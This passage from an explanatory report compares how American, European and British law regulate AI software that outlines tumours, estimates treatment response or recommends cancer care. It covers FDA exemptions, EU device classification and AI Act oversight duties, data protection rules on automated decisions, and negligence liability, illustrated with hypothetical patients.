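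Congress also limited the exemption in two ways. It does not cover software that fits the legal description of a class III device, the highest-risk class. Software also loses the exemption if the health secretary formally finds, after a comment period, that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Several of the FDA's examples of exempt software list chemotherapy drugs, which suggests that software does not fall into class III merely because it concerns cancer treatment.

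### Five programs for Mrs Marsh

| What the program does | Status | Closest example in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines the tumour on the scan | Device | Determining the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule |
| Estimates from the scan whether drugs will help | Device | Estimating the risks of a lung transplant, with medical images among the inputs |
| Reads the radiologist's written report and lists treatments from guidelines | Not a device, if the oncologist can review the basis | Listing follow-up options from a radiologist's report of low bone density |
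| Reads the same report and gives one treatment | Fails the criterion on recommendations, but the FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate | Summarising a radiologist's findings and adding one diagnostic recommendation from guidelines |
| Drafts the radiation plan from the scan | Device | Creating an individual radiotherapy plan from CT or MRI for a professional to review |

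The outlining program makes no recommendation, and on IMDRF's scale it could count as software that only informs. It is still a device under United States law because it analyses an image. The program that lists treatments bears much more directly on the choice between surgery and radiotherapy, yet it could reach Mrs Marsh's oncologist without any FDA review.

The same fact can cross this line when somebody writes it down. The size of Mrs Marsh's tumour is a measurement to be made on an image until the radiologist reports a 46-millimetre mass. After that, it is medical information. The FDA also accepts a summary of a legally marketed detection program's findings, such as the number of marks it made, as medical information. If the radiologist had signed the software's 52 millimetres without noticing the collapsed lung, a treatment program using her report would have started from the wrong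 size and perhaps the wrong stage, with no scan to check them against.

The rule is still defensible, because an oncologist can compare a list of treatments with the guideline it came from, but nobody can check by eye how software turned a tumour's texture into a 30% chance of response. A radiologist has also read the scan before her report reaches the treatment program. The argument is strongest for software that matches a diagnosis to a published guideline and much weaker for a language model that composes its own advice from the same report. The FDA mentions AI only in passing, as one possible method behind a recommendation. The law firm Covington points out that the agency has not explained how chatbots for clinicians could meet the criteria.

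A likelihood that a program calculates from text is harder to classify than one from a scan. The FDA would not enforce device rules against a program that uses clinical characteristics and published evidence to estimate the chance of death or complications within a year of a lung transplant. Adding medical images to the inputs would bring the program back under FDA oversight. Yet Cooley lists software that predicts a patient's response to treatment among the kinds that remain devices. None of the FDA's examples classifies software on that basis, and the transplant example suggests that the FDA might not enforce device rules against a text-based estimate of Mrs Marsh's response.

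Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) covers new AI software that uses three-dimensional mammograms to predict breast cancer risk up to five years ahead. Software like this cannot use the exemption because it analyses images. A program that instead reads a woman's family history, earlier mammogram results and genetic status from her records can use it, even if it recommends that her doctor consider more frequent mammograms.

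Software that works from text can still be a device. The FDA classes a program as a device if it reads a radiologist's score for a suspected stroke and indicates whether to start a particular drug, because the output is both specific and urgent. A professional's review does not take software out of regulation either. In the radiotherapy example, a professional will review the plan, but the program still fails three of the four criteria because it analyses images, does not work from medical information and generates a specific treatment directive.

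### When software gives only one recommendation

Until January 2026, the FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a medical device if it gave a single answer instead of a list of options, or if it gave a risk score for a specific disease. Covington explains that to avoid this, developers seemed to need a list for every situation, even when only one option was medically appropriate. If a patient could safely take just one antibiotic, the program would have had to list worse ones too. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions that Congress had not written. Part of the dispute was whether the Act's use of the plural "recommendations" meant that software had to offer more than one.

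Under the FDA's interpretation, a program that gives a single answer still fails the criterion on recommendations, but the agency no longer intends to apply device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger say that the FDA is choosing not to regulate software that fails the criteria, and that it could withdraw this concession later. Their reading fits the text better than that of Cooley, which describes the change as allowing single recommendations to count as non-device software. Gonzalez and Newberger also worry that risk scores could endanger patients if companies have not properly validated them.

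Covington notes that the FDA does not explain how developers should judge when one option is "clinically appropriate". The FDA comes closest to a definition for diagnosis, where software may give one answer if the alternatives are highly improbable. But several treatments can be reasonable at once, and the best one depends on what the patient values. In one of the FDA's examples, software assigns people with chronic back pain to a single path, such as conservative care or referral to a surgeon, although some could presumably choose either. In another, software drafts a treatment plan for people with cognitive impairment, based partly on their preferences.

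Mrs Marsh had two reasonable treatments and chose the one her tumour board had not favoured, so a program that printed only "drugs, then surgery" would seem to fall outside the FDA's concession. Its developer could reply that surgery was the preferred treatment in guidelines for her stage, or could add a form for her preferences and claim that her answers left only one option. Deciding that only one option is appropriate is most of the treatment decision, and the developer would be making it before the oncologist saw the case.

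Some programs can name a single drug without the concession. The FDA's exempt examples include software that identifies a patient as part of the group for which the agency has approved a particular chemotherapy drug. Formally, the software reports that the patient qualifies for the drug and leaves the doctor to decide whether to give it.

### Where the requirement for a clinician comes from

Device status gives the FDA authority over software but does not itself require a person to approve the output. That requirement depends on the intended use the FDA authorises. A pathologist must approve each ArteraAI Prostate report because the authorised use includes that step. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients is also a device, and it may involve no clinician.

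The exemption for decision support, by contrast, covers only software that advises health professionals and lets them review the basis of the advice. So the statute presumes independent clinical judgement, as a general rule, only for programs that the FDA does not review.

The FDA has started to consider how it would regulate software that acts alone. Its discussion paper of August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, covers AI that generates text and other open-ended output. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA proposes to judge risk partly by what the software does, from giving information to acting with full autonomy, and partly by how much harm a wrong output could cause. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives a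 health risk score as an example of only giving information, and prescribing a drug or starting a set of clinical orders as examples of autonomous action.

The paper is not guidance and changes no policy. Comments closed on 19 October, and FDA official Rick Abramson has said the agency is aiming for formal guidance, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports. If the FDA adopts a scale of this kind, the software's role in the decision would matter more, but only for software that already counts as a device. The scale would not cover a treatment program that does not count as a device because it reads text.

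### Detection, diagnosis and triage software

Most programs that look for disease on scans belong to one of four FDA categories. The Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, lists these categories with their section numbers in the federal regulations.

| Category | Section | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Medical image analyser (CADe) | 892.2070 | Detects suspicious areas |
| Diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer (CADx) | 892.2060 | Gives a diagnostic score for a finding that the user has selected |
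| Detection and diagnosis software (CADe/x) | 892.2090 | Combines both tasks |
| Triage and notification software (CADt) | 892.2080 | Helps to prioritise scans and alerts staff |

None of the four is meant for radiotherapy outlines or treatment likelihoods, though the program that marked Mrs Marsh's mass and blood vessel would be detection software. All four are in class II, the middle device class. Before selling a class II product of this kind, the maker must send the FDA a premarket notification, or 510(k), and wait for the agency to find the product substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

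In October 2025 the radiology AI company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt many future products from the 510(k) requirement. A maker with one earlier clearance for detection or diagnosis software could have sold new products in any of the three detection and diagnosis categories without another one. For triage software, it would have needed an earlier triage clearance. The maker would also have had to monitor its products after sale and meet conditions on transparency and training. Under the statute, the petition would have succeeded automatically if the FDA had not answered within 180 days.

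The FDA refused the exemption on 1 April 2026, so these products still need premarket review. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that the agency considered the exemption against the public interest and beyond its legal power. Carey, describing the FDA's letter, reports that over several years the agency had put every 510(k) under one product code for such software on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of the makers already had a clearance for similar software, which undermines the idea that one clearance shows a company can do without review.

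The FDA was also unwilling to treat radiologists' checks as a substitute for its own. One consideration in granting an exemption is whether users would readily detect that a product had become less safe before it caused harm. Harrison.ai argued in its petition that radiologists would, through routine testing or by looking at the images themselves. The FDA answered that a doctor often cannot know whether the software is right until after a misdiagnosis. On a screening mammogram, for example, the doctor may need a biopsy to tell a correct mark from a false alarm.

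The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) also objected that the exemption would admit entirely new kinds of product as well as modest updates. The American College of Radiology did not reject the idea outright, but AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition* reports that the college wanted fewer makers and devices to qualify and wanted the FDA to see directly how companies complied. Harrison.ai responded in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that it had never aimed to reduce safeguards and that slower access to new tools harms American patients. The FDA suggested that makers instead use predetermined change control plans, in which they agree specified future changes with the agency in advance.

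### The decisions that states reserve for clinicians

Device law mainly governs products, while the states license the people who practise medicine. Several states have passed laws on what those people must decide for themselves. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 1979, which covers clinical care in general. Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* (2026) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027 and describes Washington and Utah laws on insurers. BenefitsPRO's *California governor vetoes PBM bill and private equity deal review bill* (2024) mentions SB 1120, an earlier Californian law on insurers.

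| Law | Who must comply | Decisions covered | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1979 (2026) | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | Care that decision support informs | Keep the ability to exercise independent judgement |
| Texas SB 1188 (2025) | Practitioners who use AI | Diagnosis and course of treatment | Review the records that AI creates, and tell patients about its use |
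| California SB 1120 (2024) | Health plans and disability insurers | Whether care is medically necessary | Make the decision |
| Washington SB 5395 | Health plans and benefit managers | Refusing, delaying or limiting care that needs prior approval | Make the final decision against the patient |
| Utah SB 319 | Professionals who make insurance determinations | Those determinations | Use independent medical judgement, not the AI's recommendation |

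AB 1979's two main provisions require a hospital to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals keep their independent judgement, and bar it from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person. Paubox expects risk scores, diagnostic suggestions and sepsis alerts to remain lawful as long as a professional has the final authority. Licensing boards will enforce the law. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) records a neutral position on the July version of the bill.

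The word "ability" limits what the first part can achieve, because Mrs Marsh's radiation oncologist retains the ability to correct an outline even if she approves it after a two-second look. A licensing board might decide that a hospital had not taken reasonable steps if it gave her only two seconds, but the wording sets no minimum time. Texas comes closer to requiring a human in the loop because the practitioner must review what the AI has produced, though this does not guarantee a careful review.

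The ban on independent AI has more force. A program that cleared normal chest scans without a radiologist would probably breach it, since interpreting a scan is a doctor's job. A Californian hospital might therefore be unable to use a device that the FDA had authorised to act alone, unless a court decided that the federal authorisation took precedence. It is less clear whether the ban covers tumour outlines, because trained staff who are not doctors may draw them. That would depend on which steps other Californian laws reserve for doctors.

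Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have given clinicians more protection when they disagreed with software. According to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, the bill would have let workers who provide direct care override decision support and barred hospitals from punishing them for it, even if a patient came to harm. The association opposed the bill. Holland & Knight report that Newsom praised the aims of the bills he vetoed and asked legislators to return to them. California requires hospitals to preserve independent judgement, but this package does not include AB 2575's protection for nurses and doctors who exercise it.

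The insurance laws are clearer because they name a decision and the kind of person who must make it. If Mrs Marsh lived in California, her insurer could refuse to pay for radiotherapy as medically unnecessary only if a licensed professional made that decision. Washington requires a person only for decisions against the patient, so AI alone could approve her treatment there. This is a sensible way to protect access to care, although approving an unsuitable treatment can also harm a patient. Washington also forbids relying "solely" on AI, which could still allow a reviewer to sign nearly every refusal the software proposes.

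Other rules concern discrimination and do not specify who decides. California's SB 503, which Newsom approved on 30 September 2026, covers AI that produces a prediction, recommendation or analysis to aid decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The definition in GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026) includes programs that read scans and programs that read written reports, so the law can apply to a treatment program that the FDA does not review. If a system has a known or reasonably foreseeable risk of biased effects, its developer must disclose its intended uses, the kinds of data used in training and how the developer tested it. Hospitals must monitor it and take reasonable steps to reduce the risk.

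ATA Action (2026), a telehealth trade group, asked Newsom to veto SB 503. It argued that the bill judged bias by whether one patient had a worse outcome, which can happen for many reasons, and overlooked the FDA's existing standards. The first objection is only partly right, because the final text requires the harm to be based on a protected characteristic such as race or sex. However, the text does not say how to establish that for a single patient. Comparing groups would help, but the results can be very uncertain when one group is small.

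A 2024 federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act has a similar purpose. It applies to hospitals, doctors' practices, insurers and others that receive money from the federal health department. These organisations must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of patient care decision support tools, according to a 2025 summary by the California State Assembly. A hospital could comply with both this rule and SB 503 even if its doctors followed every recommendation the software made.

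## Where do European and British law separate informing from deciding?

A program that reads Mrs Marsh's written scan report and lists her treatments would probably be a medical device in the European Union (EU), although it can fall outside device law in the United States because it never analyses an image. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019), which representatives of the member states endorsed, treats software as a device if it has a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment, does more with data than store, send or search it, and serves individual patients. A program that displays the general guideline for lung cancer is not a device, but one that picks out the options for Mrs Marsh is. The kind of data makes no difference. One of the guidance's examples is software that calculates a man's risk of prostate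 cancer from ultrasound findings, his age and laboratory measurements.

Software that only informs a doctor is still regulated in Europe. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows that the difficult question is how strictly to regulate such software.

### Rule 11 and the harm a decision could do

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), sorts devices into classes. Its Rule 11 covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class depends on what those decisions may cause:

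- **Class III:** death or an irreversible deterioration in the patient's health.
- **Class IIb:** a serious deterioration in health, or a surgical intervention.
- **Class IIa:** anything less.

COCIR, the trade association for medical imaging and radiotherapy companies, explains the practical consequences of a device's class in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026). The maker of a class I device certifies it alone. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must check the maker's work, and it examines more of the technical file as the class rises. Class III devices also need a clinical investigation, with some exceptions.

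Rule 11 classifies software that informs somebody else's decision by the consequences of that decision. It does not separate informing from deciding, so leaving the choice to a doctor does not put a program in a lower class.

Mrs Marsh's 30% would help her doctors decide whether to give drugs and then operate. Since the rule mentions surgery, class IIb looks like the minimum. Read literally, the rule puts the program in class III, because the wrong treatment for lung cancer can kill a patient. Almost any cancer software could reach class III this way, and the words "may cause" don't specify how likely death has to be.

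The same reasoning applies to the radiologist's outline, because it affects the choice of treatment through the tumour's size and stage. The planning outline can reach a high class by a second route. Fimea, the Finnish medicines regulator, says that software that drives a device or influences its use generally takes that device's class. In the wording that Lexaris reproduces, class IIb includes radiotherapy machines and devices that directly influence their performance. Rule 11 would still apply if the maker of an outlining program argued that its outline influences the beam only indirectly, through planning software and a doctor's approval. The argument would gain the maker little, because a product takes the highest class that fits it.

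### The proposal to rewrite the rule

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Rule 11 based on IMDRF's scale of informing, driving, and treating or diagnosing. Al Khayat, a Commission official, said the aim was to match the class to the clinical risk and keep software with little effect on patients out of the higher classes, RAPS reported. For a critical condition such as lung cancer, software that informs would be in class IIa, software that drives would be in class IIb, and software that treats or diagnoses would presumably be in class III.

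COCIR objects that "inform" and "drive" are too vague for legal use. For example, it is unclear whether software has to set out options as well as gather information to count as informing. Much software gives a single conclusion, so a strict regulator could decide that nearly all of it drives decisions. Makers also write their own statements of intended purpose, so two companies could sell the same likelihood program, one "to inform" tumour boards and the other "to guide" them, and have it placed in different classes.

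Class I is supposed to be the default in the draft, but a later line puts output for a "non-serious situation" in class IIa, which according to COCIR leaves class I empty. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* also expects almost all medical software to stay in class IIa or above. The wording could also push software into a higher class, because the line on class III covers output for a critical condition with a risk of death without mentioning whether the software informs or drives. Since the highest class prevails, Mrs Marsh's 30% could fall in class III even if the software only informs. The Commission can hardly have meant this, and Al Khayat conceded that turning a matrix into words is very complicated.

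COCIR would drop both terms and classify software by whether a health professional oversees its output. The table compares the three versions for a patient with lung cancer.

| Software | Present Rule 11 | Commission's proposal, as apparently intended | COCIR's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood that a tumour board weighs with other facts | IIb or III | IIa | IIa |
| Likelihood that guides the next treatment, with a doctor's review | IIb or III | IIb | IIa |
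| Planning outline that an oncologist approves | IIb or III | IIb | IIa, or IIb if it influences the machine |
| Treatment choice that takes effect without review | IIb or III | III | III |

COCIR's test has the advantage that an inspector can check whether a professional sees the output before anyone acts on it and can reject it. COCIR adds that the oversight should be clinically meaningful and not merely formal. But the class would still depend on what the maker intends, and a maker can write "for use with professional oversight" as easily as "informs". In the German experiment on bladder outlines, most of the original error remained after physicians reviewed them. A rule that lowers the class because somebody reviews the output should require evidence that the review works. COCIR's member companies would also benefit from the lighter checks.

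The present rule applies until the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agree on a new text. The Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The full Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December, and negotiations can then begin. In June, the Council's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) recorded that the governments needed more work to reach a common position.

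### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties concerning the people who oversee "high-risk" AI. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess it. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, concludes that this covers the vast majority of AI devices and excludes only those that makers can certify themselves. A device's class under Rule 11 therefore also determines whether the AI Act's rules on human oversight apply.

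Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the overseer to do five things:

1. **Understand** what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults. Mrs Marsh's radiologist should know that the outlining program tends to confuse collapsed lung with tumour.
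2. **Remain aware of automation bias**, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for a person's decision.
3. **Interpret the output correctly.** The oncologist should know that the 30% is the chance of substantial shrinkage and not of longer life.
4. **Disregard, override or reverse the output**, or decide not to use the system for a particular patient.
5. **Intervene in the system or stop it**, with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

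The second item, on automation bias, matters most for outlines and likelihoods, since both inform somebody's decision. Few laws mention automation bias by name, but the duty is only to help overseers stay aware of it, and awareness may do little. A maker could arguably comply by putting a warning in the manual and providing a training video. The power to override also helps little when the software misses something, as it did for Taib's mammogram readers, because there is no output to reject.

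Article 14 also does not require a human in the loop. Oversight must suit the risks, the setting and the system's degree of autonomy, so for some devices it might be enough for a person to watch the system and be able to halt it. The article is stricter about certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Generally, no one may act on a match from these systems until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, but the article has no such rule for tumour outlines.

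Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use and tell the maker if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. The Act does not mention time, but "support" could reasonably include enough time to check an outline slice by slice. On that reading, a department that scheduled thirty approvals an hour would have a weak claim to have supported its oncologist, even if she had the authority to redraw the outlines.

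The Act gives patients less than it gives clinicians. It entitles people to an explanation of an individual decision, and requires that they be told when high-risk AI is used to help decide about them, but only for a separate list of uses. These include credit scoring, recruitment and the triage of emergency patients, but not tumour outlines or treatment likelihoods. Mrs Marsh would have to rely on medical consent and data protection law instead.

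### When the duties begin

Lawmakers postponed these rules in 2026 through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the new start date for the duties on high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Taylor Wessing gives the previous date as 2 August 2027. Makers and hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the amended text requires no particular level of knowledge.

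Older products may avoid the new rules for longer. If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore still be buying an outlining program in 2029 that was not designed with Article 14 in mind. However, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which may include many products for public hospitals.

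The AI Act will apply alongside device law. Manufacturers had asked for a single set of rules, and the Omnibus introduced something close to that for machinery but not for medical devices. MedTech Europe (2026), a trade association, regretted the parallel requirements. The Commission can limit AI Act duties where device law already contains equivalent ones.

The duties could still change before they begin. The proposal that would rewrite Rule 11 would also make device law the main framework for medical AI and limit how far the AI Act applies. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, wants the Parliament to delete that part because it would stop requirements such as human oversight from applying. The Parliament's health committee supports removing duplicate requirements and wants the Commission to write rules adapted to medical AI, but it also wants hospitals to have rules on human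 oversight of high-risk devices. The German testing bodies' association, TÜV-Verband, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The manufacturers' complaint about duplication is fair for risk management and technical files, which both laws require, but weaker for Article 14. Device law requires makers to reduce user errors but has no equally specific list of what an overseer must be able to do.

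### When a score is already a decision

European data protection law already applies to these programs. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as explicit consent. The exceptions are narrower for health data. A hospital would need safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

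In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a defence similar to a hospital's natural one, that its doctors decide and its software only advises. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sends it to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA for information about her data. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

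The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, perform or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also worried that if only the lender's choice counted as the decision, the woman would get no explanation of how the score worked, because SCHUFA would not owe her one and the lender did not know.

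The Court was ruling on credit, so whether this reasoning covers treatment likelihoods is open to argument. A treatment likelihood strongly resembles a credit score in some ways. It is also a probability about a person, calculated from personal data, and the treatment that follows can affect the patient at least as much as a loan. The same gap in protection may exist, because an oncologist usually can't explain how the software calculated a 30% likelihood from a tumour's texture. The closest parallel is a test like Artera's, where a company's own laboratory calculates the result and sends it to the doctor. If the hospital runs the software itself, it both produces and uses the score, so the patient has one organisation to question.

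The main difference is how much the recipient relies on the score. A lender may never meet the applicant, but Mrs Marsh's doctors examined her, discussed her case and asked what she wanted, so nobody could sensibly claim that they drew strongly on her 30% score. If the hospital refused drugs before surgery to everyone who scored below 25%, and doctors almost never made exceptions, the score would work much as SCHUFA's did.

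Counting how often treatment follows the score won't settle whether the score informs or decides treatment, because a good score and a good doctor will often agree. In the Australian study of Artera's test, about 170 of the 200 men had a negative result, and only 12 of those went on to choose hormone therapy. About 93% therefore acted in line with the result, which looks like "almost all cases", but 63% of all the men had already planned to do without hormones before they saw any result. The increase suggests that the test influenced decisions, yet each man had discussed it with his doctor, and many of those with a positive result still decided against hormones. A court would have to look at how people reached these decisions as well as at the totals.

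Consent doesn't fully answer the argument from SCHUFA either. When Mrs Marsh signs for radiotherapy, she agrees to the treatment, which is not the same as explicit consent to an automated decision. Consent also protects her only from treatments she is offered. If a score below the cut-off meant that nobody mentioned drugs and surgery, she would have no chance to accept or refuse them. The argument is therefore strongest for treatments that a hospital withholds.

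The argument that software has made the decision is weaker for an outline than for a likelihood. The oncologist can check the outline against the scan and must approve it before treatment, but nobody can see whether a likelihood of 30% is right. If she approved every outline unread, a patient could argue that software had decided where the radiation went, but the Court's reasoning, which concerned a score passed from one company to another, would not fit those facts well.

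Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment still apply for now, but the Commission has proposed loosening the article. A draft compromise among national governments appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights group. The governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations will start once the Parliament has a position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

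### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the rule on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Profiling means using software to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health, so producing a treatment likelihood counts as profiling.

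The British test depends on the person's contribution to the decision, while the Court in SCHUFA looked at the weight of the score. The two approaches should often give the same result. A doctor who applies a 25% cut-off without considering the patient would probably fail the British test, and Mrs Marsh's tumour board would pass it easily. British courts don't have to follow SCHUFA, which was decided after the UK left the EU, but they may take it into account.

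The Act relaxed the restrictions on automated decisions for most personal data but largely kept them for health data. A hospital that let software alone make a significant decision from a patient's scan would need the patient's explicit consent, or a legal basis together with a substantial public interest. It would also have to tell the patient about the decision, let her contest it, and let her ask for a person to intervene. The Act does not set a minimum time for a doctor's review or require the doctor to form a view before seeing the score. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

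### The person who must evaluate the exposure

Britain's radiation rules are more specific about who must do what. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 apply whenever a patient has an X-ray, CT scan, mammogram or radiotherapy. They give tasks to trained people whom the employer has formally "entitled" to carry them out. One of these tasks is the clinical evaluation of the outcome of each exposure, which the employer must ensure is recorded. Software can't be entitled, so a hospital that let a program clear normal chest X-rays, with no person evaluating them, would seem to break the regulations, however accurate the program was.

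A registered health professional, called the practitioner, must justify each treatment exposure by weighing its benefit to the patient against the harm. The practitioner must also ensure that staff plan the exposure of the target individually. These duties come close to reserving the decision for a person, which neither Rule 11 nor Article 14 does, but they don't determine how carefully that person checks the software's work.

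The protection also depends on the type of scan. MRI and ultrasound use no ionising radiation, so the regulations don't require anyone to evaluate them. A program that cleared prostate MRI scans on its own would still be subject to device law, data protection law and professional standards, but not to this rule. The distinction makes sense in a law about radiation doses, but it doesn't reflect how much harm a missed cancer would do.

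### The MHRA's unfinished reform

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in Britain (England, Scotland and Wales) under regulations from 2002, which are based on an older European directive with no equivalent of Rule 11. Software that estimates treatment likelihoods and is sold only in Britain could therefore be class I, with no independent check before sale. Software that outlines tumours for treatment planning might take the higher class of the radiotherapy machine it influences. In practice British and EU requirements differ less than this suggests, because Britain also accepts devices certified under EU rules and many companies sell the same product in both markets.

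In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on a new framework, with recommendations due in 2026. The agency also runs the AI Airlock, which tests how its rules work on real AI products. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* of June 2026 describes an exercise that examined how a product's functions, its connections to other systems and its use in practice can change its scope and class. A hospital would raise this problem if it turned an advisory likelihood of 30% into an automatic cut-off.

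## Who is liable when an outline or a likelihood is wrong?

If a program that regulators have allowed a company to sell contributes to an injury, courts decide who pays. Patients usually seek compensation from the clinician first. American malpractice law holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026).

The usual claim against a clinician is negligence. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, set out what the patient must prove:

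- **Duty:** the clinician owed the patient a duty of care, which is seldom in doubt once treatment has begun.
- **Breach:** the clinician's conduct fell below the standard of care, the conduct expected of a reasonably competent clinician. Courts generally judge this by what other specialists would have done.
- **Causation:** the breach caused the patient's injury.

### Two invented claims

Mr Reid has radiotherapy for a lung tumour with a finger-shaped spur. The software leaves the spur out of its outline, his oncologist approves the outline, and the cancer comes back in that spot a year later.

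To prove that the oncologist was negligent, Mr Reid has to show that a reasonably competent oncologist would have seen the spur. The software's mistake is not enough on its own. His lawyer could point to the Royal College of Radiologists' advice to check each structure on every slice, and to computer records if they show that she approved the outline within seconds. If the spur looked so much like collapsed lung that specialists still disagree about it, his claim is much weaker. He must also show that a full dose to the spur would probably have prevented the recurrence. The location of the recurrence helps him, although lung cancers can also return in places that got the full dose.

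A program gives Mrs Okafor a 15% chance of responding to a drug, so her oncologist does not offer it. The program is badly calibrated, and about 40% of patients with that score would respond. Her cancer progresses.

Mrs Okafor would struggle to show that the oncologist breached a duty by using the number, because nobody can detect poor calibration from one patient. She has a better claim if guidelines recommended the drug whatever the number was, or if the maker had not intended the program for patients like her. She could also complain that nobody told her about the drug. The UK Supreme Court held in 2015 that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about reasonable alternative treatments.

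Causation is a bigger obstacle. Civil courts normally ask whether the error more likely than not caused the harm. The correct figure was 40%, so the drug would more likely than not have failed anyway, and she loses. If the figure had been 55%, she could have recovered full compensation. Some American states compensate patients for the lost chance itself, which would give her 40% of the full amount, or $200,000 for an injury valued at $500,000. English courts have refused to do this in medical cases.

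Under the usual rule, patients who miss out on a treatment because of a wrong likelihood often cannot prove that the error harmed them. If the program led doctors to withhold the drug from 100 patients like Mrs Okafor, about 40 of them would have responded to it, but none could prove that she was one of the 40. The same problem arises with many cancer treatments, because they help fewer than half of the people who take them. Even among men with a positive result on Artera's test, hormone therapy prevented metastasis in only about one in ten, so a man who went without it because of a faulty test could hardly ever prove that it would have helped him.

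### Advice inside and outside standard care

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) analyses eight situations that differ in whether the AI recommended standard care, whether its recommendation was right for the patient, and whether the physician followed it.

| AI's recommendation | Right for this patient? | Physician follows it | Physician rejects it |
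|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | No injury | Injury, probably liable |
| Standard care | No | Injury, probably not liable | No injury |
| Non-standard care | Yes | No injury | Injury, probably not liable |
| Non-standard care | No | Injury, probably liable | No injury |

The physician is probably liable in only two of the eight situations, those in which the patient received non-standard care and was harmed. Once a patient has been injured, whether the AI was right makes no difference to liability. A physician who gave standard care is not liable, even if that meant following wrong advice or rejecting excellent advice.

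Price and colleagues concluded that the legally safest way to use AI was "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes" (quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*). They saw this as a drawback because it would give physicians a reason to ignore AI in the cases where it could improve on standard care.

Mr Reid's claim fits the table fairly well. Standard care is to treat the whole visible tumour, so the outline amounted to wrong, non-standard advice that the oncologist followed. Mrs Okafor's claim is harder to fit, because a likelihood of 15% is not a recommendation and is neither right nor wrong for a single patient. If guidelines said to offer the drug, withholding it was non-standard care, but if they left the choice open, as they often do, offering and withholding it were both within the standard.

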